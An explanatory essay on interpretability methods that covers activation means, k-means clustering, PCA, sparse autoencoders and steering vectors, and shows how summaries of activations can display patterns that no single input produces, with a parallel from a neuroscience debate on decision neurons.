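# When averages, clusters, projections and learned dictionaries of neural network activations show features that no single input produces

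## What a summary of activations is, and three questions to ask of it

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next layer. The list that a layer produces for one input is called an activation. Language models cut text into word pieces (tokens) and many image models cut a picture into patches, so in those networks one input gives an activation for each token or patch. A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, so activations have distances and angles between them. Researchers who want to know what a network has learned often collect many activations and compute a summary of them, such as a mean, a set of clusters, a flat map or a dictionary of directions. Such a summary can show a clear, easily named pattern that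 doesn't correspond to anything the network does when it processes any single input.

### Three topics in two numbers

Suppose a small network detects which of three topics a restaurant review mentions: food, price or service. Its middle layer has only two numbers, so every activation is a point on a plane. Each topic has an arrow of length 1, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart: food is (1, 0), price is (−0.5, 0.87) and service is (−0.5, −0.87). A review's activation is the sum of the arrows for the topics it mentions.

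To score a topic, the last layer multiplies the activation by the topic's arrow, number by number, adds up the results, and replaces anything negative with zero. A review about price alone scores 1 for price, while its food and service scores are both −0.5 and become zero. The network therefore scores every single-topic review correctly, even though it represents three topics with two numbers. Its scores are wrong when topics occur together. A review of food and price lands at (0.5, 0.87) and scores 0.5 on each, so the topics are right but the scores are half what they should be. A review that mentions all three topics lands at (0, 0), the same point as a review that mentions none, so no later layer can tell the two apart. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the same geometry with unnamed features.

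An arrow of this kind is a direction. A feature is a property of the input that the network both represents and uses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require that a feature's activity predict the presence of a concept and also have a causal effect on what the network does with that concept. Other writers require less. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), a feature's value depends only on the input text, so a feature can exist without any language model. A better name for this is "feature of the data". The ambiguity is old, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that a satisfactory formal definition of a feature remains elusive.

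The superposition hypothesis holds that real networks, like the review network, represent more features than a layer has dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. This works as long as few features are active at once, because they then interfere with one another only a little. Barez and colleagues still consider it a hypothesis for large language models, because the usual evidence for it is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, which can also have other causes.

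### More numbers than anyone can read

Real layers produce many more than two numbers per token. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran 500 million tokens through Gemma-2-2B, a small language model with 26 layers. The layer they studied most produces 2,304 numbers for each token, which adds up to more than a trillion numbers from that layer alone.

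There are too many activations to read one at a time, and reading them neuron by neuron helps little if each neuron responds to several things, so people summarize them. Sharkey and colleagues describe the hope that "structure in the hidden activations corresponds to the structure of neural computation". That hope is reasonable, but the arithmetic of a summary doesn't guarantee it, because the methods find whatever reproduces the activations well, whether or not later layers use it.

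### One equation behind four methods

Several popular methods turn out to solve the same problem. Write the activations as a table A with n rows, one for each activation, and d columns, one for each dimension. Then look for two other tables whose product comes close to it:

A ≈ Z Dᵀ

D is the dictionary. Each of its k columns is an atom, a list of d numbers in the same space as the activations. Z holds the codes, with one row for each activation that gives the amount of each atom used to rebuild it. The T means that D's rows and columns are swapped so that Z and D can be multiplied. The equation rebuilds each activation by adding the atoms together in those amounts. The method chooses the Z and D that minimize ‖A − Z Dᵀ‖², the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones.

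Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that k-means clustering, principal component analysis (PCA), non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) and sparse autoencoders all fit this form. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, set out the constraints side by side:

| Method | Constraint | In words |
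|---|---|---|
| k-means | each row of Z is one of e₁, …, eₖ | Every activation gets exactly one atom, at strength 1. The atom is the centroid of its cluster. |
| PCA | DᵀD = I | Atoms have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Codes can take any value, including negative ones. |
| NMF | Z ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0 | No number in either table is negative, so atoms only add up and never cancel. |
| Sparse autoencoder | Z = Ψ(A), with at most K nonzero codes in each row | A small neural network Ψ computes the codes, and each activation uses only a few atoms from a dictionary that can be very large. |

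The mean also belongs here, because it is the atom that minimises the error when only one atom is allowed and its code is fixed at 1 for every activation. The mapping methods t-SNE and UMAP do not, because they give each activation a position without a dictionary from which to rebuild it.

For an activation x, a sparse autoencoder computes the codes z = f(W_enc x + b_enc), where W_enc is a learned table of weights, b_enc is a learned list of offsets, and f is a function that sets most of the results to zero. It then rebuilds the activation as W_dec z + b_dec, where the columns of W_dec are the atoms. Many versions have no fixed limit K and instead minimise the squared error plus a penalty on the total size of the codes, which pushes most of them to zero. Sparse autoencoders are popular mainly because the dictionary can have far more atoms than the layer has dimensions (73,728 against 2,304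 in the Gemma experiments). PCA can't return more directions than the layer has dimensions, so it must miss most of the features if superposition is right.

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, write that the methods "only differ in their constraints", and they add to the list archetypal analysis, which builds its atoms as weighted averages of real activations. The constraints affect the results more than "only" suggests. Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared three of the methods on ten classes of photographs, using the second-to-last layer of the image classifier ResNet50. PCA rebuilt the activations best, with a relative error of 0.54, against 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. But when they repeated the extraction on different subsets of the photographs, PCA's atoms changed the most, scoring 0.38 on a scale where 0 means no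 change, against 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means. PCA also misses anything that does not vary. If every photograph of a dog shows the dog's head, a PCA of those photographs need not include a direction for the head.

The review network shows the same thing in an example small enough to check by hand. Suppose there are three reviews, one for each topic.

- k-means with two clusters has to put two of them together, say price and service. Their centroid is (−0.5, 0), which the last layer would score as a review that mentions both price and service, at a quarter strength each. Neither review does.
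- PCA finds that the three points vary equally in every direction. Any two perpendicular axes rebuild them perfectly, and at most one of the axes can line up with a topic.
- NMF cannot start, because some of the numbers are negative.
- A sparse autoencoder with three atoms, one in use at a time, can recover the three arrows exactly.

The sparse autoencoder does better in this case. But if it has four atoms and can use two at a time, any pair of perpendicular arrows, together with their opposites, also rebuilds every activation without error, whatever the tilt. At most tilts none of the four atoms is a topic, so a perfect fit does not identify the right dictionary. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) treats the problem in general. Different sets of concepts can produce exactly the same distribution of activations, so choosing between them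 requires extra assumptions.

This problem also occurs in larger examples. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers, from 3,200 known directions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were active far more often than others. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these activations. All four reached an explained variance of about 0.71, meaning that they reproduced about 71% of the variation among the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, that same best design found 99.9% of them. The other three found almost none but still reached an explained variance of about 0.67, so explained variance was a poor indicator of whether an autoencoder had found the true directions.

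### Three questions

An aggregation artifact is structure in a summary that looks interpretable but does not match how the network processes individual inputs. Whether a given pattern is one depends on three questions, and people tend to run them together:

1. Does any real activation lie near what the summary shows?
2. Does the network use it?
3. Does it describe the processing of individual inputs, or only the group?

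The mean of the three single-topic reviews is (0, 0), a full arrow's length from each of them, so it fails the test of nearness. The network would treat it as a review about nothing. In larger networks, a summary can produce a point that no input could. Many layers end by setting negative numbers to zero, but Fel, Boutin and colleagues point out that PCA can rebuild their activations with negative numbers in them.

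Some summaries can be useful even when they lie far from the data. Suppose that every review mentions exactly two topics. Then no activation lies near the food arrow, but the last layer still measures along that arrow whenever it scores food. A component of an activation need not resemble any whole activation, and in real dictionaries the two are very different. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders that use between 80 and 320 atoms for each activation, depending on the setting. If 160 perpendicular atoms contribute equally to an activation, the angle between the activation and any one of them is more than 85 degrees, so the two are nearly perpendicular. Whether distance from the data is a problem therefore depends on what someone claims the summary represents. A centroid or mean that represents a typical activation should have real activations near it, while an atom that represents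 one component can be useful without any nearby.

A summary can also lie close to real activations while showing a feature the network doesn't use. Suppose the middle layer of the review network had a third number that recorded the length of the review, and the last layer ignored it. The activations would fall into a long cluster and a short cluster, with plenty of real reviews near both centroids. But doubling or erasing the third number would not change any output, so length would be a feature of the data that plays no part in the network's output. Only an intervention can show this, by changing the activation along the direction in question and checking whether the output changes. Even when the output does change, the direction may be only one of several structures involved in the behavior. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that steers a language model toward or away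 from refusing requests.

Shi and colleagues make finer distinctions, separating claims about a feature into six strengths. These range from the claim that some decoder can read the feature from the activation better than by guessing, to the claim that an account built on the feature correctly predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to. They warn against assuming that each claim guarantees the weaker ones. For instance, someone can read a feature's value accurately without having found the network's own direction for it, and a rebuilt activation can preserve the network's behaviour without reproducing how the network computes it.

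Summaries most easily hide the question about individuals and groups, because averaging removes the individuals. The clearest example comes from work on circuits. A circuit is a set of connections inside a network that reproduces some behaviour when researchers blank out everything else. Researchers usually find one by scoring every connection on each example and averaging the scores. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an equal mixture of two tasks: adding numbers, and recalling which object is in which box. On their faithfulness scale, 1 means that the circuit matches the full model and 0 means that it does no better than a fully blanked-out model. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes and the boxes circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the model handles the two tasks quite differently.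 Yet the single circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as the separate circuits on their own tasks. The network does use the parts of this circuit, but they make up two mechanisms rather than one, and the high scores don't show this.

The same thing can happen within what looks like a single task. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in a task where the model has to finish a sentence with the correct one of two names. The circuits fell into distinct clusters, and in GPT-2 the cluster depended heavily on the order of the names. How much circuits overlap across examples also depends on the level of detail. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), large components such as attention heads recur across most examples of a task,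 but the individual neurons that recur make up only a small part of the circuit for any one example.

Circuits extracted from different inputs can differ even when the model processes those inputs in the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised, but each worked about as well on the other kinds of words as on its own. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the performance. Much of the variety came from the search procedure, which has to choose among interchangeable connections. Differences between single-input accounts therefore count against a group account only if each single-input account fails when tested on the other inputs.

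## Averaging activations over inputs, words or classes

The mean is the simplest summary of a set of activations. It is their element-by-element sum divided by the number of activations. The phrase "average activation" doesn't specify what the average runs over or whether an overall mean was subtracted first, and both affect what the result can show.

### What to average and what to subtract

Averaging activations over word positions, usually called mean pooling, turns a text of any length into a single list of numbers. A mean doesn't depend on the order of the things averaged, so mean pooling can lose information about word order. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) gives the example of two passages that use words like "the" and "of" equally often but in different orders, which mean pooling cannot tell apart. That is strictly true only if a word's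 activation doesn't depend on the words around it. In modern language models it does, so the activations being averaged still carry some information about order.

Averaging over inputs usually means taking the activation at one position, such as the last token, from many texts and computing the mean. The mean describes the collection of texts, and it changes with whatever else those texts have in common, such as their length or format. Averaging over classes produces a separate mean for each label, such as honest and dishonest answers, so that researchers can compare them.

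A class mean is hard to interpret by itself because activations in language models tend to share a large offset from zero. Suppose that happy texts have the mean (10, 1) and sad texts have the mean (10, −1). The cosine similarity of the two means is 0.98, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Subtracting the shared offset (10, 0) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) recommends this subtraction when there are examples of a behaviour but no natural opposite to compare them with. In the language model GPT-J, the subtraction improved results at the best layer, but not at every layer.

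The choice of overall mean also matters. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) subtracts the mean of the class means, which gives every class equal weight. If 90% of the texts in the example were happy, the mean of all the activations would be (10, 0.8) instead. Subtracting that would leave (0, 0.2) for happy texts and (0, −1.8) for sad ones. Sadness would then seem to have nine times the effect of happiness, only because the collection had few sad texts.

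Subtracting the mean of the class means can also create a pattern, because the centred class means must add up to zero. Two centred means therefore point in exactly opposite directions, whether the classes are happy and sad texts or recipes and tax forms, so their opposition is not evidence that the network represents the classes as opposites. Three centred means of equal length are always 120 degrees apart, like the three topics in the restaurant-review network, even if the network arranges the classes differently.

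### A mean that behaves like none of its inputs

Suppose a layer produces two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Half of the inputs give (3, 0) and the other half give (0, 3). A unit further on computes

ReLU(2 − |x₁ − x₂|)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This unit responds when the two numbers are close together. On every real input they differ by 3, so the unit gets 2 − 3 = −1 and returns 0. But the mean activation is (1.5, 1.5), where the numbers don't differ at all, and there the unit returns 2. Anyone who studied the unit by feeding it the average activation would conclude that these inputs excite it strongly, when none of them excites it at all.

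A nonlinear function of a mean usually differs from the mean of the function's outputs. The two always agree if the function only sums its inputs with fixed weights and perhaps adds a constant. For example, a unit that computes x₁ + x₂ returns 3 on both kinds of input and 3 on their mean. Neural networks alternate these steps with nonlinear ones, and the nonlinear steps can make the output on the mean input differ from the mean output.

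How wrong depends on how much the function bends and how widely the activations are spread. For a smooth function f of one number with mean m and variance σ²,

mean of f(x) ≈ f(m) + ½ f″(m) σ²

where f″ measures how sharply f bends. If the activations lie close together, σ² is small and the mean is a good stand-in for them. ReLU has a corner rather than a smooth bend, so what matters there is whether the activations fall on both sides of it. When the aim is to find out what a unit does on average, there is a simple way to avoid the problem, which is to run the unit on every input and average the outputs. In the example that gives 0, which is correct.

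Averaging also shortens vectors that point in different directions. For n vectors of length 1, the squared length of the mean is the sum of all the dot products between them, including each vector's with itself, divided by n². The dot products of the vectors with themselves add up to n. If the vectors are independent and equally likely to point any way, the other dot products average out to zero, so the squared length is about 1/n and the typical length is about 1/√n. The mean of 100 such vectors is only about 0.1 long. If the average cosine similarity between different vectors is c instead of zero, the squared length is 1/n + (1 − 1/n)c. With 100 vectors and c = 0.25, the mean is about 0.51 long.

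The length of a mean, relative to the lengths of the vectors averaged, shows how closely those vectors align. Researchers often discard this information. Both *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* and *IDEEA* (2026) rescale a direction to a standard length before using it. After rescaling, the mean of 100 unrelated directions is as long as the mean of 100 directions that all point the same way.

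### Steering vectors and the inputs that move the wrong way

The most common practical use of averaged activations is to make steering vectors. A steering vector is a direction that someone adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the difference between two means as a widely used way to find one. In the version that researchers have studied most, each example has a question x, an answer y⁺ that shows the behaviour and an answer y⁻ that does not. The steering vector is

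v = (1/n) Σ [a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)]

where a(x, y) is the activation at the answer token and the sum runs over all n examples. To steer the model, one adds λv to its activations at the same layer, where λ sets the strength. The offset that all activations share cancels in the subtraction, so this method doesn't need separate centring.

Early work mostly reported the average effect. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on individual inputs. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most about a model's personality and opinions, and two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they measured how far the model's score for the desired answer exceeded its score for the other answer at seven values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5. They fitted a line to these differences and took its slope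 as the question's steerability. A negative slope means steering pushes the model away from the behaviour it is meant to encourage.

Slopes varied widely within every dataset. They usually formed a single hump where steering worked well, but often formed two where it worked badly, sometimes with one below zero. In many of the datasets where steering worked badly, almost half of the questions moved the wrong way. The average of a distribution with two humps can fall in the gap between them, where there are few or no questions.

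Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the exercise with Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 of these datasets. They built the vectors from seven kinds of prompt, with 250 examples for training and 500 for testing in each case. All seven kinds had a positive effect on average, but on about a third of the test questions (3% to 50%, depending on the dataset), the gap between the two answers' scores moved in the wrong direction, either shrinking or reversing further. The model's answer to those questions may have stayed the same.

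An average can be positive even with so many failures. Suppose that steering shifts 60 inputs by +2, a large improvement, and 40 inputs by −1.5, a considerable decline. The average shift is (60 × 2 − 40 × 1.5)/100 = +0.6. No input shifts by that amount, but a paper that reported only the average would seem to describe a mild improvement on every input. Reporting the share that got worse takes no extra experiments, since the average is calculated from the individual effects.

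Collecting more data makes a mean more stable, but it doesn't make the mean more typical of individual inputs. Braun and colleagues found that vectors built from 5 to 30 examples varied a great deal from one random draw to the next, while those built from 200 to 500 examples had cosine similarities above 0.99. This shows that another few hundred inputs from the same population would give about the same mean, not that any single input would. Vectors built from the same questions with different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86 but steered about equally well, so it would be hard to call any one of them the model's direction for the behaviour.

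Part of the variation comes from the letter that labels the desired answer. Tan and colleagues randomised whether this letter was A or B so that the vector would not pick it up, but steering often still worked better for one letter than the other, and the favoured letter differed between datasets. Balancing the examples can remove the letter from the average, but it doesn't ensure that the model responds to the vector in the same way on A questions and B questions.

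The same shift can raise or lower the output of the unit from the earlier example. Adding (−1.5, 1.5) to the activation (3, 0) gives (1.5, 1.5) and raises the output from 0 to 2. Adding it to (1, 2) gives (−0.5, 3.5) and lowers the output from 1 to 0. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, Braun (2025) argues that something like this happens in real models, where a constant shift is too simple to match how they represent many behaviours. Braun also describes a real case of shrinkage, in which the steering vector gets shorter when the differences for individual examples point in different directions.

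Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for ways to predict when steering with the mean difference will work. They tested six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two classes. Its correlation with steerability across datasets and layers was 0.76. They also built artificial activations with a known true direction, where the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched that direction. This supports the explanation that steering works when the mean difference points in the right direction, though they note that a correlation can't rule out a third factor behind both. The ratio describes a whole dataset, so it can't be used to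 predict which questions steering will fail on.

A mean difference can also point to information that the network isn't using at that layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied a model's final output step to its earlier layers and counted how often the right next word already ranked first. The highest count at any layer predicted how well steering could work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in each of five models, across 24 families of prompts. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", a small trained network could recover the right continuation from layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B for 91% of prompts, but the output step recovered none before layer 18. Steering at the middle layer, a common choice, had no effect, while steering at layer 24 did. The information was already in the activations at layer 5, but adding the mean difference changed the answer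 only once the information was in a form that the output step could decode.

The best layer varies by input as well. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) used 13 of the datasets and both models from the 2024 study. Choosing the best layer for each question raised average steerability by 55% in the Llama model and 86% in the Qwen model, compared with using the best single layer for the whole dataset. These figures are an upper limit because they come from trying every layer and keeping the best one. Still, they suggest that some of the failures happen because the vector is added at the wrong layer for that input.

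Increasing the steering strength is a poor remedy for prompts that resist steering. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts resisted at ordinary strengths. A strength of λ = 8 almost always moved the score, but the model's text was then often incoherent or off-topic. Judged only by the average score, the higher strength would seem better.

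Averages can also make two different interventions look alike. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) steered a model towards implied meanings, such as reading "some" as "some but not all". One method applied the same strength to every item and the other varied it. Both had statistically significant effects overall, but the uniform method moved most items towards the implied meaning by similarly large amounts, while varying the strength preserved differences between items.

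Steering can fail for reasons other than averaging. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three other methods on up to 36 models and found that many models showed no improvement or got worse. One of the methods, DoLa, compares the predictions of different layers and doesn't use an averaged direction.

### Ramps or steps: a dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have had the same problem for longer, and one of their disputes shows how hard it can be to infer individual cases from an average. In a standard experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots, decides which way most of them are going, and reports its choice by moving its eyes. Researchers record neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a brain area involved in eye movements. Averaged over many trials, the firing rate of these neurons gradually rises or falls before the choice. The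 traditional interpretation is that the neurons add up evidence until there is enough for a decision.

But an average of abrupt steps also looks like a ramp if the steps happen at different times. Suppose a neuron jumps from 10 to 30 spikes per second on every trial, at a random moment between 0.2 and 0.7 seconds. The average rate at any moment is 10 plus 20 times the share of trials that have jumped, so it rises in a straight line. Halfway through, it is 20 spikes per second, a rate the neuron never has on any trial.

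Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, fitted a ramping model and a stepping model to the individual trials of 40 neurons whose average firing rates ramped. The stepping model fitted 31 of them better. The evidence strongly favoured steps in 25 neurons and ramps in 6. Both models reproduced the average firing rates fairly well, with the stepping model explaining 94% of the variance and the ramping model 78%, so the averages alone were a weak way to choose between them. The models differed much more in how well they predicted the variation of trials around the average. The stepping model had an R² of 0.40 for this variation, and the ramping model had an R² of −0.49, which is worse than predicting a constant.

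In *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"*, Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) objected that the comparison was unfair because the stepping model could put its step anywhere in the trial, whereas the ramping model had to start at a fixed time. They estimated that the monkey used between 70 and 310 milliseconds of evidence from trials that lasted 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, so a short ramp that began at a random time could easily be mistaken for a step. They also pointed to experiments in which a monkey saw a series of shapes, each favouring one choice by a different amount. The neurons' firing rates went up and down with each shape, which a single jump can't explain. In *Response to Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues replied that they had never made the extrapolations that Shadlen, Kiani and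 colleagues criticised.

*Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* (Zoltowski, 2019) reports that a more flexible ramping model accounted for about as many neurons as the stepping model. In many of those neurons, the fitted ramp was so noisy that it was not very different from a step. Going back to single trials was necessary, but the conclusion still depended on which models the researchers compared.

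In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine, Shadlen and colleagues (2024) recorded between 54 and 203 LIP neurons at once in two monkeys and combined them into one weighted sum for each trial. Unlike the averages, these single-trial signals wandered up and down and drifted apart over time, as they would if each monkey were adding up noisy evidence. They also helped to predict what the monkey would choose and how quickly. On this account, the averaged ramp shows a real gradual trend but leaves out the random variation that makes one decision differ from another. In *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, Talluri and Nienborg (2024) compare recording many neurons at once to watching a whole flock of birds turn instead of a single bird.

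I don't need to average trials to see such a signal, but a weighted sum of neurons is itself a kind of average.

Latimer and colleagues noted in 2015 that steps occurring at different times in different neurons could add up to a gradual signal even within one trial. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, published in 2025, describes neurons that range from ramp-like to step-like, with many in between, and attributes the whole range to one rapid reorganisation of activity at the moment of commitment to a decision.

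Neuroscientists average over trials largely because a neuron's spikes are noisy and a single recording contains few of them. In an artificial network, researchers can record every activation, and the activations are essentially the same each time the network processes the same input. Averaging them therefore removes variation between inputs rather than recording noise.

### When an average is the right tool

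An average is appropriate for questions about a group. For example, the mean effect is enough to tell whether steering raises a model's honesty score over a whole set of questions, and the spread matters only for claims about each question. Averaging activations is also safe when every later computation is linear, or when the activations are close enough together that the nonlinear steps affect them in the same way.

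*Genesis Steering* (2026) makes a stronger case for the difference between two class means. It proves that, if the activations are suitably symmetric around the axis that separates the classes, everything unrelated to the label cancels out. Both means then lie on that axis, and no other direction takes an activation across the boundary between the classes in a shorter step. Real examples may lack this symmetry. If the honest answers in a dataset are also longer, for example, length will not cancel out. The proof also covers only the activations, and moving one across the boundary does not necessarily change what the model does.

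Tan and colleagues, and later Gadgil and colleagues, kept the mean difference because they knew of no evidence that other ways of computing a single fixed vector did better. That seems a fair reason, and the lack of evidence suggests that switching to another fixed direction won't solve the problem of variation between inputs. *IDEEA* calls using one direction for every input a central limitation and proposes choosing the direction to suit the input.

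The case for averaging is strongest when the network itself computes the average. Many text encoders, which turn a text into one list of numbers for purposes such as search, end with mean pooling. The mean is then a real activation that the network produces for each text. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how much such encoders lose by it. Their score for a pair of texts is

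(1 − d_μ) × d_Σ

where d_μ is the distance between the two means and d_Σ is the distance between the ways in which the token activations spread around them, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is high when two texts have nearly the same mean but very different spreads, which is when averaging hides the most.

Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, the average score was 0.396 for BERT, a language model whose original training did not involve mean pooling. It was 0.018 for GTE-base, an encoder made by training BERT further so that the means of related texts are close together and those of unrelated texts are far apart. Seven of the eight encoders scored lower than the models they were made from; the exception, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, rose from 0.242 to 0.313. Hara and colleagues attribute the improvement to each text's token activations gathering more tightly around their mean, and suggest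 that this happens because the objective of the further training depends only on the mean. Encoders with lower scores also tended to do better on a standard set of 41 tasks (a rank correlation of −0.68). These results support mean pooling in networks trained to use it, but give much less support to averaging token activations in other models.

*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that when a language model continues a text, the mean activation over the generated tokens represents the text's meaning better than the activation of any single token does. This is a good reason to use the mean for search or comparison, but finding out how much of the benefit comes from training would require testing mean-pooled activations from a language model with random weights. The finding doesn't show that the model computes this mean or uses it to choose its next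 word.

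## Sorting activations into clusters

One mean for all the activations mixes different kinds of input together. A natural remedy is to sort the activations into groups of similar ones first and average within each group. The usual method is k-means, for which the researcher picks the number of clusters, k, in advance:

1. Choose k starting centres, for example k activations picked at random.
2. Assign each activation to the nearest centre.
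3. Move each centre to the mean of the activations assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

The final centres are the centroids. No round can increase the total squared distance between the activations and their centres, so the procedure eventually stops. Different starting centres can lead to different clusters. The procedure always returns k clusters, because k is an input and no step checks whether the activations form groups.

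### Two clusters from one bell curve

If each activation is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the activations form one group that is densest at 0. K-means with k = 2 still splits them at 0, with centroids at ±√(2/π), or about ±0.80. Replacing every activation with its centroid keeps 2/π of the variance, so two clusters explain 64% of the variance in data that have no separate clusters. Three clusters explain 81%, and five explain 92%.

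The share falls as dimensions are added. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, derive it for a bell-shaped cloud (a Gaussian distribution) in d dimensions:

explained share = (2/π) × λ₁ / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

Here λ₁ is the variance along the direction in which the cloud is widest, and the sum is the total variance. If all d directions have equal variance, two clusters explain 64% divided by d of the total. That is 32% in two dimensions, 6.4% in ten, and 0.03% in the 2,304 dimensions of the Gemma layer from the first section. But if the widest direction has half of the total variance, two clusters explain 32% regardless of the number of dimensions. An explained share therefore means little unless it is compared with the share for a single cloud of the same shape.

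The centroids also become less typical as the number of dimensions grows. In 100 dimensions of equal variance, they are still only 0.80 from the overall mean, while most activations are about 10 from the mean and almost as far from their own centroid.

Clusters that change when k-means is run again are suspect. *Gaussian Mixture Clustering Using Relative Tests of Fit* (2019) points out that a perfectly round cloud has no unique best split, since any cut through the middle works equally well. But a long, thin cloud does have a single best split, so k-means will find roughly the same two clusters in it every time. The high stability that Fel and colleagues measured for k-means is therefore not evidence that its clusters are separate groups.

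### Cutting up a continuous range

Suppose a layer stores the year of an event as a position on a line, with events spread evenly from 1900 to 2000. Five clusters would divide the line into 20-year pieces and explain 96% of the variance. A researcher who read examples from each cluster could easily name the clusters, and the names would fit, because events from 1940 to 1960 have things in common. But an event from 1941 would share a name with one from 1959 and not with one from 1939. With four clusters, the boundaries would move to 1925, 1950 and 1975, and the clusters would need new names.

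Clustering works worse for angles, because compass directions spread evenly around a ring have no natural place to cut. One run might return clusters centered on north, east, south and west, and another might return clusters centered on the four directions in between. If the ring has radius 1, the four centroids are at radius 0.90. With two clusters, the centroids are at radius 0.64, well inside the ring, where there are no activations.

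*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) uses k-means to split the activations of single neurons in an image classifier into five ranges, then looks for a label for each range. It uses five because adding more clusters mostly repeated the same labels and lowered the average score. Splitting a range into extra clusters would produce such repeats, but so could a limited vocabulary of labels.

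A simple check is to count the activations near the boundary between two clusters. If the clusters are separate groups, there should be fewer activations midway between their centroids than near either one. The line of years has just as many there, and the bell curve has more. The count should use activations that weren't used for clustering, because k-means can split activations at chance gaps when there are many dimensions and few activations. It should also be done in the original space, since a two-dimensional map can show gaps that don't exist there.

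### Choosing the number of clusters

The best possible fit never gets worse as k increases, so fit alone can't determine k. Tibshirani and colleagues proposed the gap statistic in 2001 to compare the fit with what clustering achieves on data without clusters. If W_k is the total squared distance within clusters, then

Gap(k) = (average of log W_k over reference datasets) − (log W_k for the real data)

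*Uncovering the formation of ultra-compact dwarf galaxies by multivariate statistical analysis* (2012) sets out the procedure. The researcher clusters the real data for every k up to some maximum, then does the same for many random reference datasets. There are two common ways to generate these. One draws each number uniformly from its observed range, and the other draws points uniformly from a box aligned with the data's principal components. The chosen k is the smallest one for which

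Gap(k) ≥ Gap(k + 1) − s_{k+1}

where s_{k+1} is the standard error of the estimate of Gap(k + 1). Roughly, one stops when another cluster helps the real data no more than it helps the reference data. Unlike k-means itself, this rule can return an answer of one cluster.

The rule correctly returns k = 1 for the bell curve, because two clusters explain only 64% of its variance, compared with 75% for the uniform reference data. It fails on the ring of compass directions, where two clusters explain 40.5% of the variance, compared with 37.5% for a uniform square around the ring. With enough data, the rule therefore reports more than one cluster even though the ring has no gaps. A large gap statistic shows that the data differ from a uniform box, but they can differ without forming separate groups.

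*A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function* (2011) lists other known problems with the gap statistic. It tends to overestimate the number of clusters and can fail when clusters have different densities. Some researchers suggest a bell-shaped reference distribution for clusters of unequal density, but *A Data-Driven Approach to Estimating the Number of Clusters in Hierarchical Clustering* (2016) recommends a uniform one because it performs better in many cases.

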